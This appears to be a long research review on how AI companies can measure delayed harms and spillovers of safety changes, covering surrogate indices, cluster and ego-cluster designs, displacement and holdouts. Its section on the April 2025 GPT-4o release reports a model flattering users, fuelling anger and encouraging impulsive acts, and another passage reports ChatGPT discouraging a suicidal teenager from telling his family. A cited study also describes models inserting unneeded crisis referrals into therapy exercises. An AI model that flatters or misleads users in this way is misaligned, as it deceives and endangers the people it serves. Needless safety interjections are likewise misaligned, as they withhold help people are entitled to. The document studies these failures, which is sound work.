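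In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) predict a new experiment's late effect directly from its early effects. Their method selects the past experiments whose early effects are most like the new one's and fits a regression to those. In their application, it uses the first 20 days to predict the effect on day 55. In data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, they found evidence against both full mediation and comparability. Their method relaxes the assumptions of the surrogate index, but only a company with many completed long experiments can use it.

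AI companies may have such a stock of experiments for return visits and subscriptions. They are unlikely to have one for self-harm, withdrawal from friends or fraud against non-users, since few of their experiments record these outcomes. The workshop's participants also found that a surrogate tends to work only for experiments of the same kind. For example, a link learnt from changes to break reminders may not hold for a retrained model.

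### Why permanent changes break full mediation

A job-training course ends, so its later effects can plausibly run through what participants have achieved by then, but a retrained model keeps interacting with users after investigators measure the surrogates. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) shows that such continued treatment violates full mediation even if the surrogates capture everything that has happened so far. Surrogates measured earlier cannot capture the intervention's later influence.

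In this situation the surrogate index estimates the effect of an intervention that stops when the measurement does. Suppose a break reminder lowers a user's dependence score by 0.01 points for every month it is switched on, and the reductions last. After a year the score is 0.12 points lower. An index based on the first month predicts 0.01, which is what would happen if the company removed the reminder after that month. At Pandora, the effects after a year could be more than twice as large as after two months. The index can also overestimate the effect. If users started ignoring the reminder and returned to their old habits, the early data could suggest a lasting benefit that had already disappeared.

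Tran and colleagues propose using the short experiment to learn how people change from one period to the next, with and without the intervention, and then projecting these changes forward. This requires no past data and no full mediation, but it assumes that the recorded measurements contain everything relevant to what a person does next, and that the intervention's effect on these changes stays the same over time. Both assumptions are hard to believe for chatbots. A four-week trial cannot show how people react to their fiftieth reminder, and the company will probably change the model that sends the reminders within the year.

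### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

The best-documented failure of surrogates at an AI company is OpenAI's release of a flattering version of GPT-4o, the earlier example of an A/B test that measured the wrong outcome. OpenAI used surrogates twice, first to train the model and then to decide whether to release it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that used reinforcement learning, in which a company scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to produce more of those that score highly. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings were a reasonable surrogate for the quality of ordinary replies, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users also tend to like replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main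 score, which had been limiting sycophancy, the model's tendency to flatter and agree. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI engineers produced many candidate versions and tested a handful of the best on users. According to a *New York Times* investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, the winner was a version called HH. Users preferred its replies and came back to it more often each day. The results of OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

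The people who tried the model by hand were less happy with it, though the two accounts differ on how clear their warning was. OpenAI writes that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off" but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Employees told the *New York Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to the positive test results.

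The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, called GG. This took about a day. GG was a flawed baseline, because it was one of the last couple of updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG to preserve the improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

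Thumbs-up ratings and return visits failed Prentice's condition. A user might return because an answer solved her problem or because the chatbot told her she was brilliant, and the late outcome could be very different depending on which it was. HH increased return visits partly through flattery, so the usual link between returning and benefiting no longer held. Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates made this worse, because the surrogate is likely to overrate that version.

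OpenAI's account shows that several surrogates agreed with each other and were all wrong about the model's behaviour. Flattery can raise ratings, preferences and return visits, so agreement between them is weak confirmation. We can't tell from this episode how much harm the update did. The *New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were admitted to hospital and three who died, but HH was available for only a few days and the cases have no comparison group.

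OpenAI has since said it will treat personality and sycophancy as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. Return visits remained important to the business. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used it every day, and many protested. They may have kept using it because it helped them, because they had become dependent on it, or both, and data on return visits cannot distinguish these possibilities.

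### Refusals, policy compliance and crisis referrals

Safety teams mostly use surrogates that seem closer to harm than return visits. They count how often a model refuses dangerous requests, follows the company's policy or refers a user in crisis to help. Each of these rates can improve even if harm does not decrease.

| Surrogate | How it can improve without reducing harm | What would test the link |
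|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | The model refuses people with legitimate needs, or refused users get the same help elsewhere | What users do after a refusal, including in other products |
| Policy compliance | Replies follow a policy that doesn't help the people it is meant for | Users' condition weeks or months later in each trial arm |
| Crisis referrals | The model shows a crisis line more often, but no more people contact it | Contacts with crisis services and later self-harm |

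The refusal rate is easy to raise, since a model that refuses everything scores perfectly. A company can guard against this by also measuring refusals of harmless requests. Neither measure accounts for users who ask again after a refusal, like the scammers in the earlier example.

Policy compliance, the basis of OpenAI's October 2025 figures, covers more kinds of behaviour, but its link to harm depends on whether the policy is right. When clinicians write the policy and judge the replies, a high score shows only that the model follows their recommendations, which may not work. For example, the online course in the American suicide-prevention trial taught skills from an established therapy, yet self-harm was more common among patients offered the course than among those who got usual care.

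Crisis referrals have the most obvious way of helping people, but a model can make one and still do harm in the same conversation. Khaleej Times reports that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line to Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. A grader that only counted referrals would have scored a very dangerous conversation favorably.

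Standard safety behaviour might even do harm. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) had four language models play the therapist in 250 simulated scenes from prolonged exposure therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which patients deliberately relive a traumatic memory and learn that they can bear the distress. Comforting them too early can reinforce the avoidance that the therapy is meant to overcome.

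In one scene, a patient relives a car crash, and the therapist in the reference version only asks her to rate her distress. Two of the models instead told her that she was safe and guided her through a breath, and one of them also recommended contacting emergency services or a crisis line if she could not keep herself safe. Across all scenes, AI judges flagged 274 cases of models bringing up crisis services inappropriately, 139 of them from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and two from Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the most serious scenes, three of the four models scored between 0.22 and 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness. Two of these three scored at least 0.89 for acknowledging the patient's distress, so a grader that scored only empathy would have missed the problem.

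The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title. It involved no patients and measured no health outcomes. Only six scenes were in the most serious category. Suhas and colleagues attribute the failures to safety training, but they did not compare the models with versions that lacked it, so the models' poor understanding of the therapy could also be the cause. Few people who confide in a general chatbot are doing a structured exposure exercise at the time, and reminding users that help exists is probably harmless for most of them.

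A second experiment makes the findings less consistent. The models completed exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients learn to question unhelpful thoughts. When Suhas and colleagues added statements about self-harm to some of the exercises, the judges flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 for inserting safety messages in 31% of them, compared with 0.7% of the original exercises. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite inserted none. The researchers count these messages as interference, but checking on someone who has just mentioned thoughts of self-harm could well be right.

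The judges disagreed about this kind of question too. For the exposure scenes, Claude Opus 4.6's appropriateness scores averaged 0.52 and GPT-5.4's averaged 0.90. In 396 cases, Opus rejected a reply that GPT-5.4 accepted. Suhas and colleagues found that Opus tended to take the therapy into account, while GPT-5.4 judged the replies as if they came from an ordinary supportive conversation. The value of a referral thus depends on the user's situation, which belongs in the *x* of *h*(*s*, *x*), and a company that counts referrals without recording the context gives them all the same value.

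### Whether a biased surrogate can still improve decisions

Companies have to decide whether to release a model long before they can measure its delayed harms. Many of the experts at the workshop therefore cared less about whether a surrogate is unbiased than about whether it leads to better decisions. According to Sigerson and colleagues, two organisations found that launch decisions based on such surrogates mostly matched those based on long-term results. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index using little more than a month of data estimated a campaign's effect on 18-month revenue about as well as the actual 18-month figures did. Choosing whom to target by early revenue alone did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the study had little statistical power to compare decisions based on the index with those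 based on the true outcome.

The argument is partly convincing for AI safety. A model that gives suicidal users dangerous instructions less often is very likely the better choice, even if nobody can say how many deaths it prevents. But the argument depends on how much harm the wrong choices cause. Suppose a surrogate picks the safer of two models nine times out of ten. If each right choice prevents 10 cases of harm and each wrong one causes 10, ten choices prevent a net 80 cases. If a wrong choice causes 100 cases, the same ten choices add a net 10. Netflix could count right and wrong launches equally without much danger, because a poor recommendation algorithm only loses it some viewing. A safety team also needs to know how bad the wrong choices are, which agreement rates don't measure.

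Surrogates are safer to rely on when a company can quickly undo its decision. OpenAI withdrew HH within days because users complained publicly. But growing dependence would have produced fewer complaints, and it would have looked like a success when measured by return visits. Surrogates are riskier to rely on when the company trains a model on them or uses them to pick the best of many candidates. One workshop participant gave the example of a team that knows that activity after seven days predicts activity after 60 days, and starts sending users a notification every seven days. The early measure improves, but it no longer predicts the late one.

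Narrow confidence intervals can hide these problems. Intervals for a surrogate index are often much narrower than those for the late outcome itself, because *h* predicts only part of the outcome's variation. In the example at the start of this section, a trial with a few thousand users could produce a tight interval around the predicted fall of 0.07 points. That interval would account for chance variation but not for the possibility that users leave, and it would exclude the true effect, a rise of 0.03 points. Athey and colleagues show that when full mediation or comparability fails, the method still gives a valid estimate of the effect on the index. A company could then truthfully report that predicted harm fell, but this would not establish that actual harm did.

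Relying on surrogates may also influence which interventions companies develop. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) cites research on cancer drugs suggesting that scientists favour treatments whose effects they can measure early. Safety teams have a similar incentive to work on the wording of replies, which a grader can score overnight, rather than on limits on heavy use, whose benefits might take a year to appear.

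The workshop's participants agreed that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long experiments, and that even a few are very valuable. An AI company could start with a surrogate it already uses, such as its graders' scores for crisis conversations. It would randomise a handful of safety changes, record the scores in the first weeks and measure users' well-being after a year, whether or not they still used the product. A few such experiments could show whether better scores go with less dependence and loneliness, which are common enough to measure in a trial of realistic size, but could not establish a link between the scores and rare harms such as suicide.

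## Spillovers between users and the designs that handle them

Randomisation makes the groups in a trial alike, but users in one group can still affect users in the other. Most of the estimates so far assume no interference, meaning that a user's outcome depends only on whether she got the intervention herself. Without this assumption, each of *n* users could have up to 2ⁿ potential outcomes.

*Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) compares an ordinary A/B test to looking into two parallel universes, one where everyone has the new version of a product and one where everyone has the old version. The comparison works if each user behaves as they would if everyone else had the same version. When users affect each other, people with one version react to people with the other, so each group's results differ from what they would be if everyone had that group's version.

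AI products break the assumption in at least four ways:

- **Users influence each other.** A teenager whose chatbot persuades her to see a counsellor may take a friend along. Someone who finds a way around a filter may post it online.
- **Victims are often not users.** Scammers from both arms of a trial can target the same person, who belongs to neither arm.
- **Blocked misuse moves elsewhere.** A banned user's second account may land in the other arm.
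- **Feedback retrains a shared model.** If the company trains one model on ratings from both arms, treated users' reactions change the replies that control users get. The company can prevent this by training a separate copy for each arm, but each copy then learns from only half the feedback.

### Direct, indirect, total and overall effects

Epidemiologists have worked on this problem for more than a century, because a vaccine can also protect unvaccinated people. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) traces the idea to a 1916 treatise by the malaria researcher Ronald Ross. Ross separated events whose frequency depends on how many people they have already affected, such as infections, from events whose frequency does not.

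In 2008, Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined four effects for such cases. They assumed that people form groups, such as villages, and affect each other only within their group. Let *Y*(*a*, *p*) be the average rate of harm among people with treatment *a* (1 if treated, 0 if not) in a group where a share *p* is treated. Compared with a group where nobody is treated, the effects are:

- **Direct effect:** *Y*(0, *p*) − *Y*(1, *p*), the difference between untreated and treated people in the same group.
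- **Indirect effect:** *Y*(0, 0) − *Y*(0, *p*), the difference that other people's treatment makes to someone untreated.
- **Total effect:** *Y*(0, 0) − *Y*(1, *p*), the difference between being untreated in an untreated group and being treated in a partly treated one.
- **Overall effect:** the difference in the average rate between the two groups, counting everyone.

The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. When a share *p* of users is treated, the overall effect is *p* × total + (1 − *p*) × indirect. An ordinary A/B test estimates only the direct effect, at whatever share the company treated. A company deciding whether to give everyone an intervention needs the overall effect at *p* = 1.

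The effects can differ a lot. Halloran reports on a study of whooping cough in King County, Washington, which compared areas with high and low vaccination rates. Vaccination directly reduced a child's risk by an estimated 76% in low-coverage areas but only 47% in high-coverage areas. The direct effect was smaller in high-coverage areas because unvaccinated children there were also safer, by an estimated 45%, which narrowed the gap between them and vaccinated children. The total effect was a reduction of 94%. The study was not randomised, and the interval for the indirect effect ran from 1% to 70%, but a cholera vaccine trial in Bangladesh also found that direct effects shrank as coverage rose.

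### A protective spillover and a displaced harm

Suppose that the number of users harmed per 100,000 is

10 − 2*Z* − 3*p*

where *Z* is 1 for users with a safety intervention and 0 for the rest, and *p* is the share of all users who have it. The intervention protects its own users and also other people, perhaps because users pass on less dangerous advice.

| Share of users treated | Harm among untreated users | Harm among treated users | Harm among all users |
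|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 10 |
| Half | 8.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| All | – | 5 | 5 |

In a test that gives the intervention to half of users, harm is 6.5 in the treated group and 8.5 in the control group, a difference of 2. Giving the intervention to everyone reduces harm by 5. The test misses 60% of the benefit because the intervention also reduces harm in the control group. A larger test would not correct this bias, since it would only estimate the same difference of 2 more precisely.

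Displacement has the opposite effect. Suppose a company tests a filter against scams, and each arm starts with 100 harmful acts. The filter blocks 40 in the treated arm, but 30 of these reappear in the control arm because the scammers have second accounts there. The company then counts 60 acts in the treated arm and 130 in the control arm, an apparent reduction of 54%. When it turns on the filter for everyone, the filter blocks 80 of 200 acts, or 40%. No unfiltered accounts remain, so 60 of the blocked acts reappear on other services.

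| | Acts on the company's product | Acts displaced to other services | All acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| During the test | 190 | 0 | 190 |
| After full rollout | 120 | 60 | 180 |

The real reduction is 10%. The reduction in the company's own logs after the rollout is 40%, which is closer than the test's estimate but still four times the real figure. In Hudgens and Halloran's terms, the direct effect during the test is 70 fewer acts per arm, and the indirect effect is −30 because the filter increased acts in the control arm. The total effect is 40 and the overall effect is 5.

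An intervention's direct effect can be larger than its overall effect, though investigators sometimes treat it as a minimum because they assume any spillovers will add to it. Jia, Boyer and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes*, examined this assumption in studies of how many deaths Covid vaccines prevented. In their simulated epidemics, the direct effect could exceed the overall effect if, for example, the virus became more transmissible or more deadly over time. They advise against treating the direct effect as a minimum without first checking the direction of the indirect effects. For a filter or a ban, displacement is an obvious reason to expect an indirect effect that works against the direct one.

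### Randomising in two stages

Hudgens and Halloran also showed how a trial can estimate all four effects. Investigators first randomise whole groups to different treated shares, then randomise people within each group. Suppose a company that sells chatbot accounts to schools gives the intervention from the first example to 25% of pupils in some schools and 75% in others. If *p* is the treated share in each school, harm among untreated pupils is 9.25 per 100,000 in the first set of schools and 7.75 in the second. Raising the share by 50 percentage points therefore reduces harm among untreated pupils by 1.5, which implies a spillover of 3 between no coverage and full coverage if the spillover grows at a constant rate. Adding the difference of 2 between treated and untreated pupils in the same school gives the correct figure of 5.

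Such trials are expensive, and Halloran knows of no vaccine trial that has used the design. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, analysed a similar experiment with an anti-conflict programme in American middle schools. The investigators randomly chose schools to host the programme, then randomly chose pupils within them to take part, and looked at whether those pupils' friends changed too. The design suits schools and workplaces, where most contacts stay inside the group, but a chatbot's individual subscribers don't divide so neatly into groups.

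A company may therefore first want to know whether its users affect each other at all. Guo, Lee and Toulis (2025), in *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments*, propose a test with three steps:

1. Pick a random half of the users, called focal users, and leave their treatment as it was.
2. Predict the focal users' outcomes twice, once from their own treatment and characteristics and once with their friends' treatment added. Record how much the addition improves the prediction.
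3. Randomly reassign everyone else's treatment on paper, many times, and repeat the second step each time.

If friends' treatment has no effect, the real assignment should improve the prediction about as much as the made-up assignments do. An improvement larger than those from 95% of the made-up assignments is evidence of a spillover. The false alarm rate stays at 5% even if the prediction models are poor, but the test can then miss real spillovers. Guo and colleagues tried the test only on simulated data, with 300 people in 20 clusters. It can't detect misuse that moves to another company, because that doesn't change any trial participant's outcome.

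### Exposure mapping

Aronow and Samii's method works without separate groups of users. It starts with an exposure mapping, a rule that uses everyone's treatment assignments to place each user in one of a few conditions. For example, untreated users with no treated friends could be in one condition, and untreated users with at least one treated friend in another. Researchers then compare average outcomes between conditions.

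Even though chance decides who gets the treatment, a simple comparison can mislead. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) explains that a user's place in the network affects her chance of being in each condition, and may also affect her outcome. Suppose 3,200 users have one friend each and score 2 on a harm scale, while another 3,200 have four friends each and score 4. The company tosses a coin for each user, and the intervention does nothing. Among untreated users, the expected results are:

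| Condition | Users with one friend | Users with four friends | Simple average score | Weighted average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treated friend | 800 | 100 | 2.22 | 3.00 |
| At least one treated friend | 800 | 1,500 | 3.30 | 3.00 |

Sociable users score higher and nearly always have at least one treated friend, so the simple averages make having treated friends look harmful. Aronow and Samii solve this by weighting each user by the inverse of her probability of being in her condition. An untreated user with one untreated friend had a probability of 1/4, so she counts four times, while one with four untreated friends had a probability of 1/32 and counts 32 times. The investigators know these probabilities because they designed the randomisation. In a complicated network, they can estimate them by simulating the randomisation many times.

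The method requires the mapping to capture every way in which users affect each other. If friends of friends also matter, two users in the same condition can have different potential outcomes, and the estimate may be biased. A mapping that allowed everyone to affect everyone would avoid this error, but each user would be in a separate condition, leaving no groups to compare. Investigators therefore have to choose a mapping between these extremes, based on what they know about the product. *Design-based Estimation and Inference on Quantile Exposure Effect under General Interference* (2026) still assumes that only the assignments in a user's neighbourhood affect their exposure. This is plausible for advice that passes between friends, but not for displacement, because a scammer who loses one account can defraud strangers anywhere.

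Large weights are another problem. To imitate a full rollout, investigators need treated users whose friends are all treated too. If the company tosses a separate coin for everyone, a user with ten friends has a 1 in 2,048 chance of this, so each such user is weighted to represent 2,048 users. The estimate can then depend heavily on a few people, which makes it very imprecise.

### Cluster randomisation

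Ugander and colleagues make these conditions more likely by dividing the network into clusters of closely connected users and tossing one coin per cluster. If a user and her ten friends belong to only two clusters, the chance that all of them are treated is 1 in 4, compared with 1 in 2,048 when each user is randomised separately. With separate randomisation, the variance of the weighted estimate can grow exponentially with the number of friends. Ugander and colleagues prove that with well-chosen clusters the variance grows at most linearly, as long as the number of people within reach doesn't increase too quickly with each additional step through the network.

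They also allow a looser condition, such as having at least 80% of a user's friends treated. More users then qualify, which makes the estimate more precise, but their experience only approximates a full rollout.

Clusters need more users, because people in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes and each additional member adds less information. The sample size from the usual formula must increase by a factor called the design effect:

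1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number of people in each cluster and *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of two people in the same cluster. With clusters of 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is about 11. A trial that needs 10,000 individually randomised users needs about 110,000 in clusters.

A correlation of 0.01 is plausible for common outcomes such as loneliness, but it would usually be much lower for rare harms. The correlation equals the variance of the true rate between clusters divided by the total variance of individual outcomes. For the earlier harm that affects 14 in 100,000 users a year, the correlation is only 0.000035 if the rate varies between clusters with a standard deviation of half its mean. Randomizing clusters of 1,000 users would then require about 3% more users than randomizing individuals. But if the clusters are regions of a million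 people, the design effect is 36, and the trial that needed 10.7 million users per arm would need about 385 million. Harms that spread from person to person, such as imitated suicides, would have a higher correlation.

*Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the unit of randomisation can matter on a real platform. The researchers divided about 370 million users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video service, into 73,340 clusters based on who follows, messages and shares videos with whom. They then tested the same changes, meant to encourage sharing, in two simultaneous experiments. The measured increase in shares was 7.8% with individual randomisation and 26.6% with cluster randomisation. People who receive a video tend to send one back, so in the individual experiment treated users also increased sharing in the control group.

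Even the higher figure may be too low. In the cluster experiment, 90% of shares between participants stayed within the same arm, compared with 50% in the individual experiment. But these percentages exclude shares with people outside the experiment, which ran on only 2% of users. Across the whole network, fewer than half of all shares stayed within a cluster, so treated users probably still sent many videos to people without the changes.

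Spillovers from sharing on Kuaishou are easier to contain than those from most harms, because the platform records who sends what to whom. A chatbot company usually doesn't know who its users' friends are. It could cluster users by school, employer or town, but friends in other towns would fall into other clusters.

### Ego-clusters

If clusters are so well separated that all of a user's friends have the same treatment as she does, investigators can't distinguish the effect of her treatment from the effect of theirs. An alternative is to build many small clusters, each made up of one person (the ego) and some of her direct contacts (the alters). Most egos are then surrounded mainly by people with the same treatment, but enough ties cross between clusters to reveal the spillover.

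In *Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects with the Ego-Cluster Experimental Design*, Liu, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared experimental designs on the friendship network of 1,214 pupils from five schools in the anti-conflict experiment. They simulated outcomes from a model fitted to the real data. In this model, the true effect of treating everyone is 0.27, of which 0.21 comes from friends' treatment.

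| Unit of randomisation | Number of units | Typical error, effect of treating everyone | Typical error, spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual pupils | 1,214 | 0.100 | 0.094 |
| Large communities | 12 | 0.078 | 0.217 |
| Ego-clusters | 239 | 0.070 | 0.080 |

With large communities, the typical error in the spillover estimate was as big as the spillover itself. Having few clusters can also make statistical tests unreliable. In other simulations by Liu and colleagues, a test based on large communities had a false positive rate of up to 14%, instead of the intended 5%. Ego-clusters gave more accurate estimates and more reliable tests. However, the simulated outcomes depended linearly on friends' treatment, and real spillovers may be harder to estimate.

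### Separating users from victims

Many safety interventions act on one person to protect another. A two-sided design randomises the potential offenders and measures the outcome among the potential victims. LinkedIn uses ego-clusters for a less harmful version of this problem, changing what viewers see in their feeds and measuring how the people who write the posts respond. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Su and Yan, 2026) describes the method.

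Individual randomisation would show no difference between writers, however large the effect, because about half of each writer's viewers would have the new feed and half the old one. LinkedIn instead assigns each writer to an arm and puts as many of her usual viewers as possible in the same arm. The writers' own version of the product doesn't change. The main difficulty is that viewers read posts by many writers, so a viewer can't always be in the same arm as all of them. Su and Yan measure this leakage as the share of a writer's audience in the wrong arm, giving more weight to frequent viewers.

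Leakage was 30.0% at first. Dropping every writer with more than 20% leakage removed 85% of the writers but reduced overall leakage only to 28.7%, because the viewers of the dropped writers still read posts by the others. Su and Yan then removed the writers with the most leakage in small batches and reassigned their viewers after each batch. After five rounds, leakage had fallen to 17.5%, and 83% of the writers remained. The paper's abstract claims a threefold reduction, but the reduction in these results is smaller. For job advertisements, grouping employers that attract the same applicants before forming the clusters reduced leakage from 15.3% to 6.7%.

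Investigators can correct for the remaining leakage. If *a* is the share of treated viewers among writers in the treatment arm and *b* the share among writers in the control arm, then

full effect = observed difference / (*a* − *b*)

With 17.5% leakage in both arms, *a* − *b* is 0.825 − 0.175 = 0.65, so the full effect is about 1.5 times the observed difference. The correction assumes that each additional treated viewer has the same effect. This may well be wrong for serious harms, since a single scammer can take all of a victim's savings.

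A messaging service with a built-in AI writing assistant could adapt the design to test a scam filter. It would group senders who write to the same people, turn on the filter for some groups and count fraud reports among the recipients. But LinkedIn's clusters work because people mostly keep reading the same writers, while scammers look for new victims. Even at LinkedIn, leakage for job advertisements rose from 6.7% to 8.5% within two weeks. The method also excludes the writers with the largest audiences. A trial of a filter against fake intimate images would likewise have to exclude the most famous victims, who may be the ones offenders target most. Su and Yan reweight the remaining writers to resemble the full population, but reweighting can't correct for a type of writer that is missing altogether.

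### Adding up neighbours' outcomes

Another approach keeps individual randomisation and changes the analysis. Peng, Ye and Zheng (2025), in *Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments*, add each user's own outcome to the outcomes of her friends, then compare the average sum for treated users with the average sum for untreated users. (This simple form applies when each user has a 50% chance of treatment.)

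The first invented example shows why this works. Suppose everyone has ten friends, and *p* now stands for the share of a user's friends who are treated. Treating one user lowers her own harm by 2 and each friend's harm by 0.3. Total harm falls by 5, which is also the effect per user of a full rollout. The usual comparison measures only her own outcome, so it gives 2.

The method is unbiased if the effects of different friends add up. If they don't, some bias remains, but it shrinks with the square of the spillover's strength, so for weak spillovers it is much smaller than the bias of the usual comparison. However, the estimate is noisier. For a fixed number of users, Peng and colleagues' upper bound on the variance grows with the fourth power of the number of friends, which is slower than the exponential growth under inverse-probability weighting.

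In a test on a real network of 81,306 Twitter accounts with simulated outcomes, the method's typical error was 0.06, compared with 1.22 for the usual comparison and 0.52 for the best of five cluster designs. The simulated spillovers were close to additive, which favours the method. The method also requires a map of who affects whom. A company that could link a blocked scammer to his next account could use the method to measure displacement, but it would probably block that account too.

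### Switching the whole product on and off

If everyone in a market affects everyone else, splitting users into groups can't prevent spillovers. A switchback design gives all users the same version at any one time and switches between versions over time, for example by tossing a coin every hour. It suits spillovers that fade quickly. Suppose a new filter sends so many conversations to human reviewers that urgent cases have to wait. An A/B test would miss this delay because both arms share the same reviewers. Switching the filter on and off from day to day would reveal it if the reviewers cleared their backlog every night.

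The main danger is that effects carry over into the next period. Suppose scammers attempt 100 acts a day, and a filter blocks 40 of them on the days it is on. If scammers retry 30 of the blocked acts the next day, when the filter is off, the company sees 60 acts on filtered days and 130 on unfiltered ones. These are the same misleading numbers as in the displacement example, but here the misuse has moved between days instead of between accounts. Longer periods reduce the share of days that carryover affects, but they leave the company with fewer periods to compare, since a year has 365 days but only 52 weeks.

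Peng and colleagues simulated the trade-off for a ride-hailing service in Manhattan. A higher price puts off some riders, which leaves more cars for the next ones. The simulated company switched prices separately in about 60 zones. The usual comparison was off by more than 70% for all period lengths from two minutes to an hour, probably because cars also move between zones. Combining 15-minute periods with the neighbour method reduced the bias by more than half and the typical error by about 35%.

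Su and Yan rejected switchbacks for LinkedIn because writers take days to respond and their past experience keeps influencing them. The objection is even stronger for studies of emotional dependence on a chatbot, which may take months to build up. Switching users between a warm and a guarded model every week also gives them an experience they would not have under a full rollout of either model.

### How much misuse moves after a ban

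If an intervention blocks a share *b* of harmful acts and a share *m* of the blocked acts reappears elsewhere, the real reduction is *b*(1 − *m*). In the displacement example, *b* is 40% and *m* is 75%, so the real reduction is 10%. If only 20% of the blocked acts reappeared, the reduction would be 32%. The company can observe *b* in its logs, so most of the uncertainty is about *m*.

The best-known measurements come from social media. In 2015 Reddit closed several communities for harassment, including one that mocked fat people and one devoted to racism against Black people. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan et al., 2017) found that more members than expected left the site, and that those who stayed reduced their hate speech by at least 80%. Hate speech did not change significantly in the communities they moved to. Little of the harm seems to have moved elsewhere on Reddit,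 but the study could not follow the people who left the site.

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021) followed two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites, one of Donald Trump supporters and one of incels, men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Both communities posted less and attracted fewer newcomers after the move, but the Trump supporters' posts showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation. Only part of the activity therefore moved to the new sites, and a count of posts would miss the change in their content. The study was not randomised.

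Few researchers, if any, have published a comparable measurement for an AI service. The Reddit results may be too optimistic for AI misuse, because a hateful community loses much of its audience when it moves, while a scammer needs only another model that will write a persuasive letter. But someone who makes a fake image on impulse may not bother to install new software. The share of offenders who move probably depends on how determined they are and how good the alternatives are, so a company shouldn't apply one estimate to every kind of misuse.

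### What one company cannot see

All of these designs compare outcomes that the company can observe under assignments that it controls. If a banned user downloads an open-weight model and runs it on his own computer, no company has a log of what he does next. Neither a different randomisation nor a larger trial can recover that information. The company also can't withhold an intervention's effects on the outside world from its control group. If criminals publish a way around the new filter, users in both arms can read it, and the comparison between the arms may miss the damage. It may also miss failures shared by all users of one model.

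Competing companies could compare encrypted identifiers of banned accounts to estimate how many people reappear at a competitor. The estimate would miss people who use a new identity or an open-weight model. The companies would also have to share data about people whom one of them may have banned by mistake.

Investigators can measure harm by counting victims, without following offenders. Several companies could introduce a filter in randomly chosen regions first, and investigators could compare fraud reports or surveys of victims across all regions, whichever product the offender used. This would capture harm from offenders who switch to another company's product, and harm to people who don't use AI. But it takes many regions, as the design effect of 36 shows, and it works only if offenders and victims live in the same region. Online scams often cross borders, so a filter in one region may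 mainly protect people in another.

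## Long-run holdouts: keeping some users or content without the intervention

When a company decides that a safety intervention works, it usually gives the intervention to everyone, which leaves no comparison group. In a holdout, the company keeps a small, randomly chosen set of users or content without the intervention after launch, often for months or years. It can then measure slow effects directly instead of predicting them from early signals. The best-documented holdouts come from social media.

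### How companies build a holdout

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) describes a holdout that Twitter started in June 2016 and was still running five years later. It tested the ranking of posts rather than a safeguard, but a safety holdout could be built the same way. Twitter randomly assigned 1% of accounts to a control group without the ranking algorithm and 4% to a treatment group with it, and each account stayed in its group for as long as it existed. Twitter also randomised new accounts at creation. Users in the treatment group could temporarily switch the algorithm off, but the analysts still counted them as treated, which gives an intention-to-treat effect.

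Even a clean holdout needs a precise estimand. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that Twitter users held out from the algorithm saw about 38% fewer posts a day, but that the share of those posts that were "marginally abusive" was about 8% higher. Multiplying 0.62 by 1.08 gives 0.67, so these users saw about a third fewer abusive posts in total. The algorithm lowered the share of abusive posts but raised their number, so whether it made things better or worse depends on which outcome is measured.

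In a safety holdout, the company must also decide which protections the held-out users keep. It can freeze their protections as of a certain date or cut them to a minimum. It then records the same outcomes for them and for everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms typically measure teams' progress against a holdout over 6 to 12 months, while the experiments behind a launch decision last one or two weeks.

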